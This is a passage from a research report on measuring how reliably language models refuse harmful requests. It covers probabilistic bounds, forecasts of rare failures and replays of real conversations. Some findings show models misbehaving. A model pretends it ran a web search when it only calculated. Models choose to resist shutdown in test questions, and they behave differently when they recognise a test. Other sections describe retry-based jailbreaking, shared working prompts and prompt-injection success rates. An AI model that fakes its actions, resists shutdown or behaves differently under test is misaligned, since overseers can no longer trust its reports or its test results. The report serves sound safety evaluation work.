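The methods so far count failures in a sample of answers. For a single request, one can instead calculate the probabilities of particular harmful answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, its probability is 0.001.

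A model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token and is far too large to search completely. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search part of the tree and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The true chance of a harmful answer is at least this total, because any harmful answers they missed would only add to it. Unlike a confidence interval, this bound doesn't depend on random sampling.

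The search chooses which branches to follow by comparing the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless sample answers to the same request. It favours branches that are likely and whose activity resembles that of the harmful samples. When a partial answer is already harmful, the search adds its probability to the total and stops following that branch. If the comparison were a poor guide, the search would be less efficient, but the bound would still be valid.

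In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so the Clopper-Pearson interval for the chance of a harmful answer ran from zero to 5.2%. With the same budget, the search proved that this chance was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.4 million. Together, the two results place the model between 1.3 and 6.4 nines on this request. The lower bound shows that the model doesn't always refuse, but its reliability could still be well above or below five nines.

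Nazeri and colleagues conclude from harmful answers like these that the model cannot be certified as safe, which follows only if the standard is zero risk. A developer with a target of one failure in 100,000 could accept a true rate of one in 2.4 million. To show that a model misses its target, the lower bound on its failure rate has to exceed the target for enough requests to affect the overall rate. A request that makes up a millionth of the harmful traffic adds almost nothing to that rate, even if the model fails on it every time.

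The proof also depends on the grader. In most of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so a warning that mentioned one of them would have counted. If the grader labels harmless answers as harmful, the "lower bound" can exceed the true probability of harm.

A low or zero result is no evidence of safety, because the search may have missed the harmful branches. For Phi-4, another small model, the lower bound on a similar request was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at one setting, while ordinary sampling could not rule out a failure rate of 26%. Certifying safety requires an upper bound, which the tree could in principle provide. If the harmless answers found so far have a total probability of 99.999%, the chance of a harmful answer is at most 0.001%.

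In practice, the probability is spread over too many different answers. If the most likely token at each step has a probability of 95%, the most likely 100-token answer has a probability of only 0.6%, and the rest is spread over an enormous number of variations. The search also cannot stop at the first words of a refusal, because a harmful answer can start the same way. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama about robbing a bank, one harmful answer they found began by emphasizing that robbery is a serious crime, then described common methods.

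## Can tests before release predict failures after it?

A test before release covers far fewer requests than the model will later receive, and nobody knows what people will ask it. Since a test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to forecast the rate itself. Anthropic extrapolates from the riskiest test requests to a much larger number of similar ones, and OpenAI runs the new model on real past conversations before releasing it.

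### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

If a model answers each test request only once, the tester learns only whether that answer was harmful. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Anthropic, 2025) instead estimates the probability that each request produces a harmful answer. A request that does so once in 100 tries will probably pass a single-answer test, but it is far more worrying than one that does so once in a billion.

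The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of every test request, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test requests that scored at least as high. In a test of 1,000 requests, this is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
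4. Fit a straight line: ln(share) = a × score + b.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where the score is −(ln n + b) ÷ a, and convert that score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n requests.

The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the largest values come closer to following one of three patterns as the sample grows. The line is straight because Anthropic assumes one of these, the Gumbel pattern.

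Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest has a failure probability of 10⁻², the tenth riskiest has 10⁻⁴, and the eight in between lie on the same line. The exponent halves from −4 to −2 between a one-in-100 request and a one-in-1,000 request. On a straight line, it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in rarity.

| How rare the request is | Failure probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
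| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻², or 1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁵, or 32% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁰·²⁵, or 56% | Forecast |

With one answer per request, this test would find no failures about 98% of the time. But 100,000 requests are forecast to include one for which about a third of the model's answers would be failures. Adding up the failure probabilities along the whole line gives about 5.7 failures per 100,000 requests, or 4.2 nines.

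### How accurate were the forecasts?

Anthropic tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 requests meant to extract information about it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250. Anthropic reports that when the researchers extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

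Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is often so small that even an error of a factor of 50 hardly matters. A more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key term. Its forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, though they went no further than 10,000 requests. In 75% of the cases where no test request failed more than half the time but a later one did, the method had predicted that one would.

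The researchers also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Their forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors rose to 14 and 18 points, and the gap between the methods narrowed.

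None of these experiments came close to the scale of a deployed chatbot. The longest forecasts used 1,000 requests to estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer in 500,000, and the typical error grew from a factor of 14 at 10,000 requests to a factor of 23 at 500,000. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion would mean extrapolating across six orders of magnitude. Anthropic argues that this is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but did not test it because simulating that many requests would cost too much. The test requests and the later ones also came from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users ask for something new.

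### When the forecast is too high or too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the errors of Anthropic's method mathematically. When the method's assumptions hold, its forecast tends to be too high. This is partly because noise in the ten top scores flattens the fitted line, and a flatter line reaches a rarity of one in n only at a higher score. The bias appears for almost any number of top scores and any forecasting distance that a developer would choose. It matches Anthropic's results, in which forecasts for the dangerous substances were too low only 34% of the time. Overestimating is the safer error, although it could delay the release of a model that is good enough.

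The forecast can be much too low if the test misses a rare group of requests on which the model does badly. For refusals, the group might be requests about one subject in one language. Suppose it makes up 0.15% of requests. A test of 100 requests has an 86% chance of including none of them, but 2,000 real requests have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary requests, and a line through them doesn't account for the rare group.

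The line can also bend. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several measures, including toxicity, on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chats. The shape of the tail varied so much between measures and test sizes that no single correction would work for all.

They therefore tried to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they split a set of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that stood in for deployment, forecast the worst results in the larger set from the results in the small one, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. On its own, this often made models predictable by making them worse, so they blocked any adjustment that would increase the risk on a task.

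In one experiment, the system prompt of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, contained a password and instructions never to reveal it. Most requests tried to extract the password with moderately difficult tricks, and a rare few used much stronger attacks. On passwords not used in training, the squared forecast error fell about 60-fold, roughly an eightfold drop in the error itself. Ordinary fine-tuning to prevent leaks made leaks just as unlikely, but it reduced the squared error less than 20-fold and changed the model's everyday behaviour far more.

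In the other experiment, a program had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The squared error fell 14-fold, about the same as the 15-fold reduction from ordinary training. A simple correction to the forecasts then increased these reductions to 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively.

Both experiments are small, and the researchers planted the rare failures themselves. A developer using the method would need examples of the rare failures to include in training. The forecast would still not cover kinds of failure that nobody has found yet.

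### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's method, deployment simulation. The researchers take real conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader labels the replies, and the share it marks as bad is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels real replies to check the forecast.

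The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 categories of bad behaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and the other nine mostly covered dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

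The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The nines are shares of all replies, not just those to harmful requests.

| Category | Forecast | Observed | Observed nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 3.8 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 3.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 3.2 |
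| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 3.5 |

Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within two to five times the observed rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, or less than a fifth of a nine.

The observed rates describe real traffic, unlike the scores in system cards. The rates for the eleven kinds of disallowed content add up to 312 per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, or 2.5 nines over all replies. Sexual content and harassment account for more than half of that total. The true total may be lower, because one reply can count in two categories and the grader may flag harmless replies.

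The number of nines over harmful requests must be lower still, but Williams and colleagues don't report how many requests were harmful. For self-harm, we can make a rough guess from OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, which would mean 50 in every 100,000. If all 3.7 unsafe replies answered such messages, the model failed on about 7% of them, or 1.1 nines. The two figures come from different models and graders, so the real failure rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

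### The 21-fold miss

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Calculator hacking isn't a refusal failure, but a developer who relied on the forecast would have expected 4.8 nines of reliability and gotten 3.5.

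To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated setting. This difference explained most of the largest errors. They estimate that without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

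### Better than hard prompts, but not better than assuming no change

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the hard prompts whose results appear in its system cards. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in seven, about what guessing would achieve. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the scores stayed the same while the rate in real traffic rose, fell and rose again. A model's failure rate in use can therefore change a lot even when its score on a set of hard prompts stays perfect.

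The simulation did less well in the study's main statistical test, which compared it with the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the observed rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test found no evidence that it was better (p = 0.66). On disallowed content alone, it was closer in 7 of 11 categories, and the average scores were almost equal.

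Many rates had barely changed from GPT-5.2, so predicting no change was often accurate. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change prediction in eight. That is useful because a developer mainly looks for big changes, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

The researchers deserve credit for registering the test in advance and reporting that they failed it. The registration was imperfect because they improved the simulation and revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later found two errors in the comparison figures, and correcting these made the simulation look worse.

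OpenAI has begun to publish such forecasts when it releases a model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicts that about 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy without other safeguards. OpenAI describes the method as experimental and warns of "significant biases" in some estimates.

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can use the public ones in WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average, even though its conversations date from 2023 and 2024. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, which rarely appear in those chats.

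### How rare a failure can a replay reveal?

For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues calculated a detection threshold of 0.00286% of replies, or 4.5 nines. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 examples and almost certainly at least ten. Their automated audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic, and they assumed it would notice any behaviour that occurred ten times. There is little evidence for this assumption. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before release, but that behaviour was fairly common, and it is the only new misbehaviour they know of from the whole period. It first appeared in GPT-5.1.

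For behaviours it already tracks, OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure failure rates below one in 200,000 messages, or 5.3 nines. This rate is a share of all messages, including harmless ones. If 0.1% of messages are harmful requests, one failure in 200,000 messages is one in 200 harmful requests, or 2.3 nines. A model with three nines on harmful requests would then fail once in a million messages, and a model with five nines once in 100 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling.

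### Models that recognise a test

These forecasts all assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Suppose a model fails on one harmful request in 100,000 when it treats the request as part of a test, and on one in 1,000 otherwise. If it treats 99% of test requests this way but only 5% of requests in real use, it will score 4.7 nines in the test and 3.0 nines in use. A longer test would only measure the wrong failure rate more precisely, and extrapolating from the riskiest requests would repeat the error.

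To see how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use.

| Conversations | Share that GPT-5.2 labelled as tests |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

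A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested for alignment. They found them in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 27% of a set of tests for scheming, in which a model has a chance to deceive or sabotage. This method misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

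These results favour replayed conversations, but they don't show how far models' recognition of tests distorts refusal scores. The study's conventional tests covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding and mathematics, not refusals. OpenAI's hard refusal prompts come from real traffic and may be much harder to recognise as tests. In September 2026, OpenAI cautioned in the alignment section of its GPT-6 Astra card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

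Agents are harder to replay convincingly because they use tools. A test must not let an unreleased model delete real files or send real emails, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had access to the original files and records of past tool use. OpenAI has since replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. The model drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

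### What each method can and cannot see

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Failures common enough to occur in the sample | Rarer failures, and failures on requests unlike those in the test |
| Extrapolation from the riskiest requests | How the risk grows with more requests of the same kind | Any dangerous group of requests that is absent from the test |
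| Training for predictable failures | Rare failures of a kind the developer already has examples of | Rare failures that nobody has found |
| Deployment simulation | Failure rates in everyday use, down to about one in 200,000 messages | Rarer failures, and requests that people make only after the release |

Extrapolation and simulation could offset some of each other's weaknesses. A developer could replay real conversations, estimate the failure probability of the riskiest ones by sampling many replies, and extrapolate from those estimates. The requests would be realistic, and the forecast could cover failures too rare to appear in the replay. Anthropic suggests building test sets from past use. But past conversations can't include the requests of hostile users who study a new model's refusals and keep rewording their requests until one works.

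## What happens when a request is repeated or comes from an attacker?

Anyone who gets a refusal can ask again. How much repeating a request helps depends on whether the model's failures are spread evenly across harmful requests or concentrated in a few, and an average failure rate doesn't measure that.

### Two models with three nines

Suppose two models each refuse 99.9% of harmful requests. The first has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a harmful answer each time someone sends any harmful request. The second always gives a harmful answer to the same 0.1% of harmful requests and never to the rest.

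With the uniform model, someone who sends the same request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer. With the blind-spot model, repeating a request doesn't change the result, but someone who finds a request that works can use it as often as they like. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produce at least one harmful answer. It includes a mixed model that fails one time in ten on 1% of requests and never on the others, so its average failure rate is also 0.1%.

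| Times someone sends each request | Uniform | Mixed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

A tester who sends each request only once can't tell these models apart. Out of 10,000 harmful requests drawn at random, each model fails on about ten, with the same random variation in the count for all three. The quickest way to distinguish the uniform model from the blind-spot model is to resend the ten requests the model failed on. The blind-spot model will fail on all ten again, while the uniform model has a 99% chance of refusing all ten.

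The average does set limits. If a model's average failure rate is m, the share of requests that fail at least once in k tries must lie in this range:

m ≤ share that fail at least once ≤ 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

A model that scores three nines on single tries can comply at least once with anywhere from 0.1% to 63% of harmful requests when each is repeated 1,000 times. The lower figure is for the blind-spot model, which always complies with the same 0.1% of requests and always refuses the rest, and the upper figure is for the uniform model, which has an independent 0.1% chance of complying with any request on each try.

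Neither model is safer in every respect. The uniform model will eventually answer any request, even the most harmful, if someone repeats it enough times. Most people who want a specific kind of harmful help will never get it from the blind-spot model. Its failures are also easier to fix because a developer can reproduce them, whereas the uniform model has no specific request where it is weak.

### Asking 10,000 times

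Angell and colleagues measured where some real models lie between these extremes. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to five small models that anyone can download. Each model first answered every request once on its least random setting, which picks the most likely token at each step. It then answered every request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, giving about 3.1 million answers per model, and a grading model labelled them.

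| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when asked once | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When requests were repeated, the number that Llama-3.1-8B failed on at least once rose from about five to about 230, and Olmo's rose from one to 56. Olmo's requests evidently differ a great deal in how likely they are to fail. If all 313 had the same 0.3% chance of failing, each would have failed many times, and if one always failed while the others never did, the count would have stayed at one. For the 82% that never failed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on each one's failure rate.

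The single answers and the repeated ones used different settings, so some of the increase may come from the added randomness rather than from repetition.

Grading errors also matter much more when one bad label in 10,000 is enough to count against a request. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would record a failure on 63% of requests even for a perfect model. Only 17.9% of Olmo's requests were marked as failures, so the grader probably wrongly flagged no more than about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. It may make more mistakes on the other models' answers.

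Repetition also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B initially failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 answers per request it had failed on more. A buyer choosing between them would need to estimate how often users will retry.

### A change of wording

People who retry a request often rephrase it. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of 309 of the requests, with no attempt to trick the models being tested. The rewordings often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. These are the estimates for one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes:

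| Model | Failure probability, original wording | Failure probability, riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Phi-4 had six nines of reliability on the original wording and 0.7 nines on the riskiest rewording. Someone who kept sending the original would need about a million tries on average to get a harmful answer, but only about five if they happened on the riskiest rewording.

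The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, because random error helps determine which one is highest. But when the researchers sampled answers to the riskiest rewordings directly, harmful answers did appear sooner. Testing only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk, however many times the tester repeats it.

Angell and colleagues measured such small probabilities with importance sampling, drawing answers from deliberately less safe versions of each model. Where they could check the results, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so only the developer of a closed model like GPT-6 Astra, or someone the developer gives access, could use it on that model.

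All five models are small, and the experiment tested them on single requests, without the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models do before answering. The percentages aren't estimates for the leading chatbots, which might fail far less often or in a different pattern.

### Up to 100 repeats on four models

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) repeated the same prompts many times and varied the randomness of the answers. The method is based on how electronics makers expose parts to heat and vibration to bring out faults sooner. The test used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered every prompt 100 times on the least random setting, 50 times on a middle setting and 20 times on a more random one.

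In a conventional test with three answers per prompt, GPT-OSS scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma scored 0.978. Their failure rates over 100 answers per prompt differed much more, and depended on what counted as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Harmful answers, and answers that don't clearly refuse | 1.7% | 19.5% |
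| All of these, and garbled text | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide large differences in reliability. That is true in general, but repetition probably didn't reveal this difference, because an average over three answers per prompt is noisier than an average over 100 but not systematically higher or lower. The conventional test gives half credit for an answer that doesn't clearly refuse. Under that rule, GPT-OSS would score about 0.92 on the 100-answer results and Gemma about 0.88. Both are well below their original scores, so something else about the two tests, perhaps how the scores were calculated, must explain much of the gap.

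Repetition can reveal which prompts fail only some of the time. For all four models, fewer prompts had no failures after the repeats than in the conventional test. Broadwater found that the estimated failure rates stabilized after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That is enough to measure a rate of several percent, but even 100 answers without a failure can't rule out a 3% failure rate on a given prompt.

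GPT-OSS's failure rate, counting garbled text, fell from about 8% on the least random setting to about 3% on the most random one. The other three models' failure rates changed little.

A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), shows that failures were concentrated in a minority of combinations of prompt and model. With three answers per prompt, the average failure rate was 14.4%, yet 81.7% of the combinations had no failures. If the failures had been spread evenly, only about 63% would have had none. The combinations that failed at least once did so on about 79% of their answers, which is much closer to the blind-spot model than to the uniform one. Part of the reason is that a model on its least random setting tends to repeat itself. The arithmetic errors that Kim and colleagues studied were also concentrated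 on particular inputs.

### Are the leading models consistent?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently current models answer easy questions, but it did not test harmful requests. It has 544 questions, such as how many mugs are in a picture, in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total.

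The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of groups on average. That is a drop from between 1.4 and 1.7 nines to about 0.8 nines. The table shows four of the 18 models.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
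| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The difference between the third and fourth columns comes from questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. For GPT-6.2 Astra the difference is only 0.4 points, so Astra is very close to the blind-spot model on this test. On any given question, it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right for only about 70% of groups. For GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, the difference is 24.5 points, and retrying would often change the result. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the average shortfall across all 18 models on the 16-answer measure to questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half to inconsistency between tries.

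Small changes to a question also affected whether models answered correctly. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any wrong answers had them on only one of the four variants. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. A weakness that many models share is especially useful to an attacker, who may be able to find it in one model and use it on another.

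The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates are higher than they would be on typical easy questions. Most of the mistakes (73%) came from misreading images, which has little to do with refusing harmful requests. But the test shows that a strong model can make the same mistakes consistently, and retrying won't expose them.

### Chosen requests and shared successes

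Everything so far assumes that requests arrive in some natural mix, and the average failure rate depends on that mix. Attackers, however, choose their requests. Someone who knows a request that works half the time will send only that one, so for them the model has 0.3 nines, even if it has five for everyone else. An average over ordinary traffic gives almost no information about the worst request, because a request that nobody has sent yet doesn't count toward the average.

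Attackers can also share what they find. Suppose a model with five nines receives one million harmful requests a day and gives ten harmful answers. Someone discovers a request that always works and posts it online, and the next day 1,000 people send it once each, on top of the usual million requests. The model gives 1,010 harmful answers that day and drops to about three nines, although nobody has changed it. With a uniform model, no request works better than any other, so there would be nothing worth posting.

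Attackers also learn from refusals. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, which is reasonable when someone resends the same words. It underestimates the chance of at least one success when an attacker, or an attacker's program, uses each answer to improve the next attempt.

### Scores by number of attempts

One way to measure resistance to attackers is to give them a fixed number of attempts. OpenAI does this in its GPT-6 Astra card, using automated attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its answers. The model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, so its score can only stay level or fall as n grows. OpenAI reports that Astra, again without production safeguards, did better than earlier models against attackers that the company had not used in training.

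The card also reports results by number of attempts for indirect prompt injection, the planted instructions discussed earlier. On a set of 1,810 attacks collected by the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although these are not refusal rates, they show how much the number of attempts matters. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, a single attempt on Astra would succeed about 0.6% of the time, or 2.2 nines. If Astra always failed in a few scenarios and never in the others, a single attempt would succeed 8.5% of the time, or 1.1 nines. The 15-attempt figure alone is consistent with any single-attempt rate between these two, but OpenAI also plots the results for one and ten attempts.

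Testing thousands of attempts on every request is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a way to predict the results from a smaller test. They ran three automated attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using 159 harmful requests. They assumed that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It follows that for large n,

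share of requests still unbroken after n attempts ≈ C × n^(−α)

The researchers estimate the constants C and α from the smaller test. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−α). If α is 0.4 and 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000 and 6% after 10,000. A small α means many requests have a success probability close to zero, so extra attempts help the attacker less.

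Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points because it assumed that any request that failed 100 times would never succeed. The actual share that succeeded within 1,000 attempts on GPT-4.1 mini ranged from 72% to almost 100%, depending on the attack and the grader. That model is from 2025, so these figures are not a guide to current models.

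The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts allowed. On GPT-4.1 mini, one attack succeeded on fewer requests than another on the first attempt but on more within 15 attempts. A developer who tested only single attempts would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous when attackers can retry.

The same formula can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In three cases, the researchers used 200 attempts per request to predict how many it would take to break 95% of the requests. The predictions were within 20% of the true numbers, which were 223, 320 and 484. None of these tests went beyond 1,000 attempts. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so it may underestimate attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

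Broadwater objects that adversarial testing is good for finding weaknesses but doesn't produce failure rates that can be compared across models. Reporting scores by number of attempts partly solves this if every model faces the same attackers with the same budget. Even then, a score applies only to those attackers. A model that withstands 1,000 attempts by one program might fail on the third attempt by another.

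### Which figure suits which threat?

The right measure of reliability depends on who is making the request. The table shows three measures for the uniform and blind-spot models, which both average three nines.

| Who is asking | Suitable measure | Uniform | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user, who asks once | Average failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A persistent user, who sends one request 100 times | Share of requests that fail at least once in 100 tries | 9.5% | 0.1% |
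| An attacker, who will use any weakness | Average tries to the first success, then to each later one | 1,000, then 1,000 | 1,000, then 1 |

For ordinary users, the average failure rate is enough, as long as the test requests resemble what people really send.

A developer has to choose how many tries, k, to assume for a persistent user. Someone typing by hand may give up after ten refusals, while a program can send thousands of requests overnight. Some software retries automatically when a model refuses, so an ordinary user can become a persistent one without noticing. A developer could base k on its own records of how often people resend refused requests, and should include rewordings, since they can matter more than exact repeats.

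For attackers, the useful measure is the effort needed for a first success, in attempts, hours or money. An average can mislead because some requests may never succeed, which would make the average infinite. It is better to report the share of requests that succeed within several budgets, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and how often each successful request works when sent again.

Suppose an answer costs one cent. Getting a harmful answer from a uniform model then costs about $10 on average at three nines and $1,000 at five. Without a limit on attempts, even $1,000 would be a small expense for a well-funded group. If the weakness is a blind spot, the group pays to find it only once, and everyone it tells can then get a harmful answer for a cent until the developer fixes the blind spot.

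## Can added safeguards supply more nines, and at what cost?

System cards mostly report tests of the model alone, but a deployed service can add other safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks harmful requests or staff who review suspicious accounts. In theory, this is an easy way to gain nines. Suppose the model fails on 1% of harmful requests and a classifier also misses 1%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, of harmful requests, so two layers with two nines each give four nines.

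Now suppose that 10% of each layer's misses have a common cause, such as a language that neither the model nor the classifier learned well. These requests, 0.1% of the total, get past both. The remaining misses, 0.9% for each layer, overlap only by chance, on about 0.008% of requests. The combined miss rate is about 0.11%, just short of three nines.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two layers miss | Nines | Three layers miss | Nines |
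|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 4.0 | 0.0001% | 6.0 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 3.7 | 0.01% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 3.0 | 0.10% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 2.3 | 0.50% | 2.3 |

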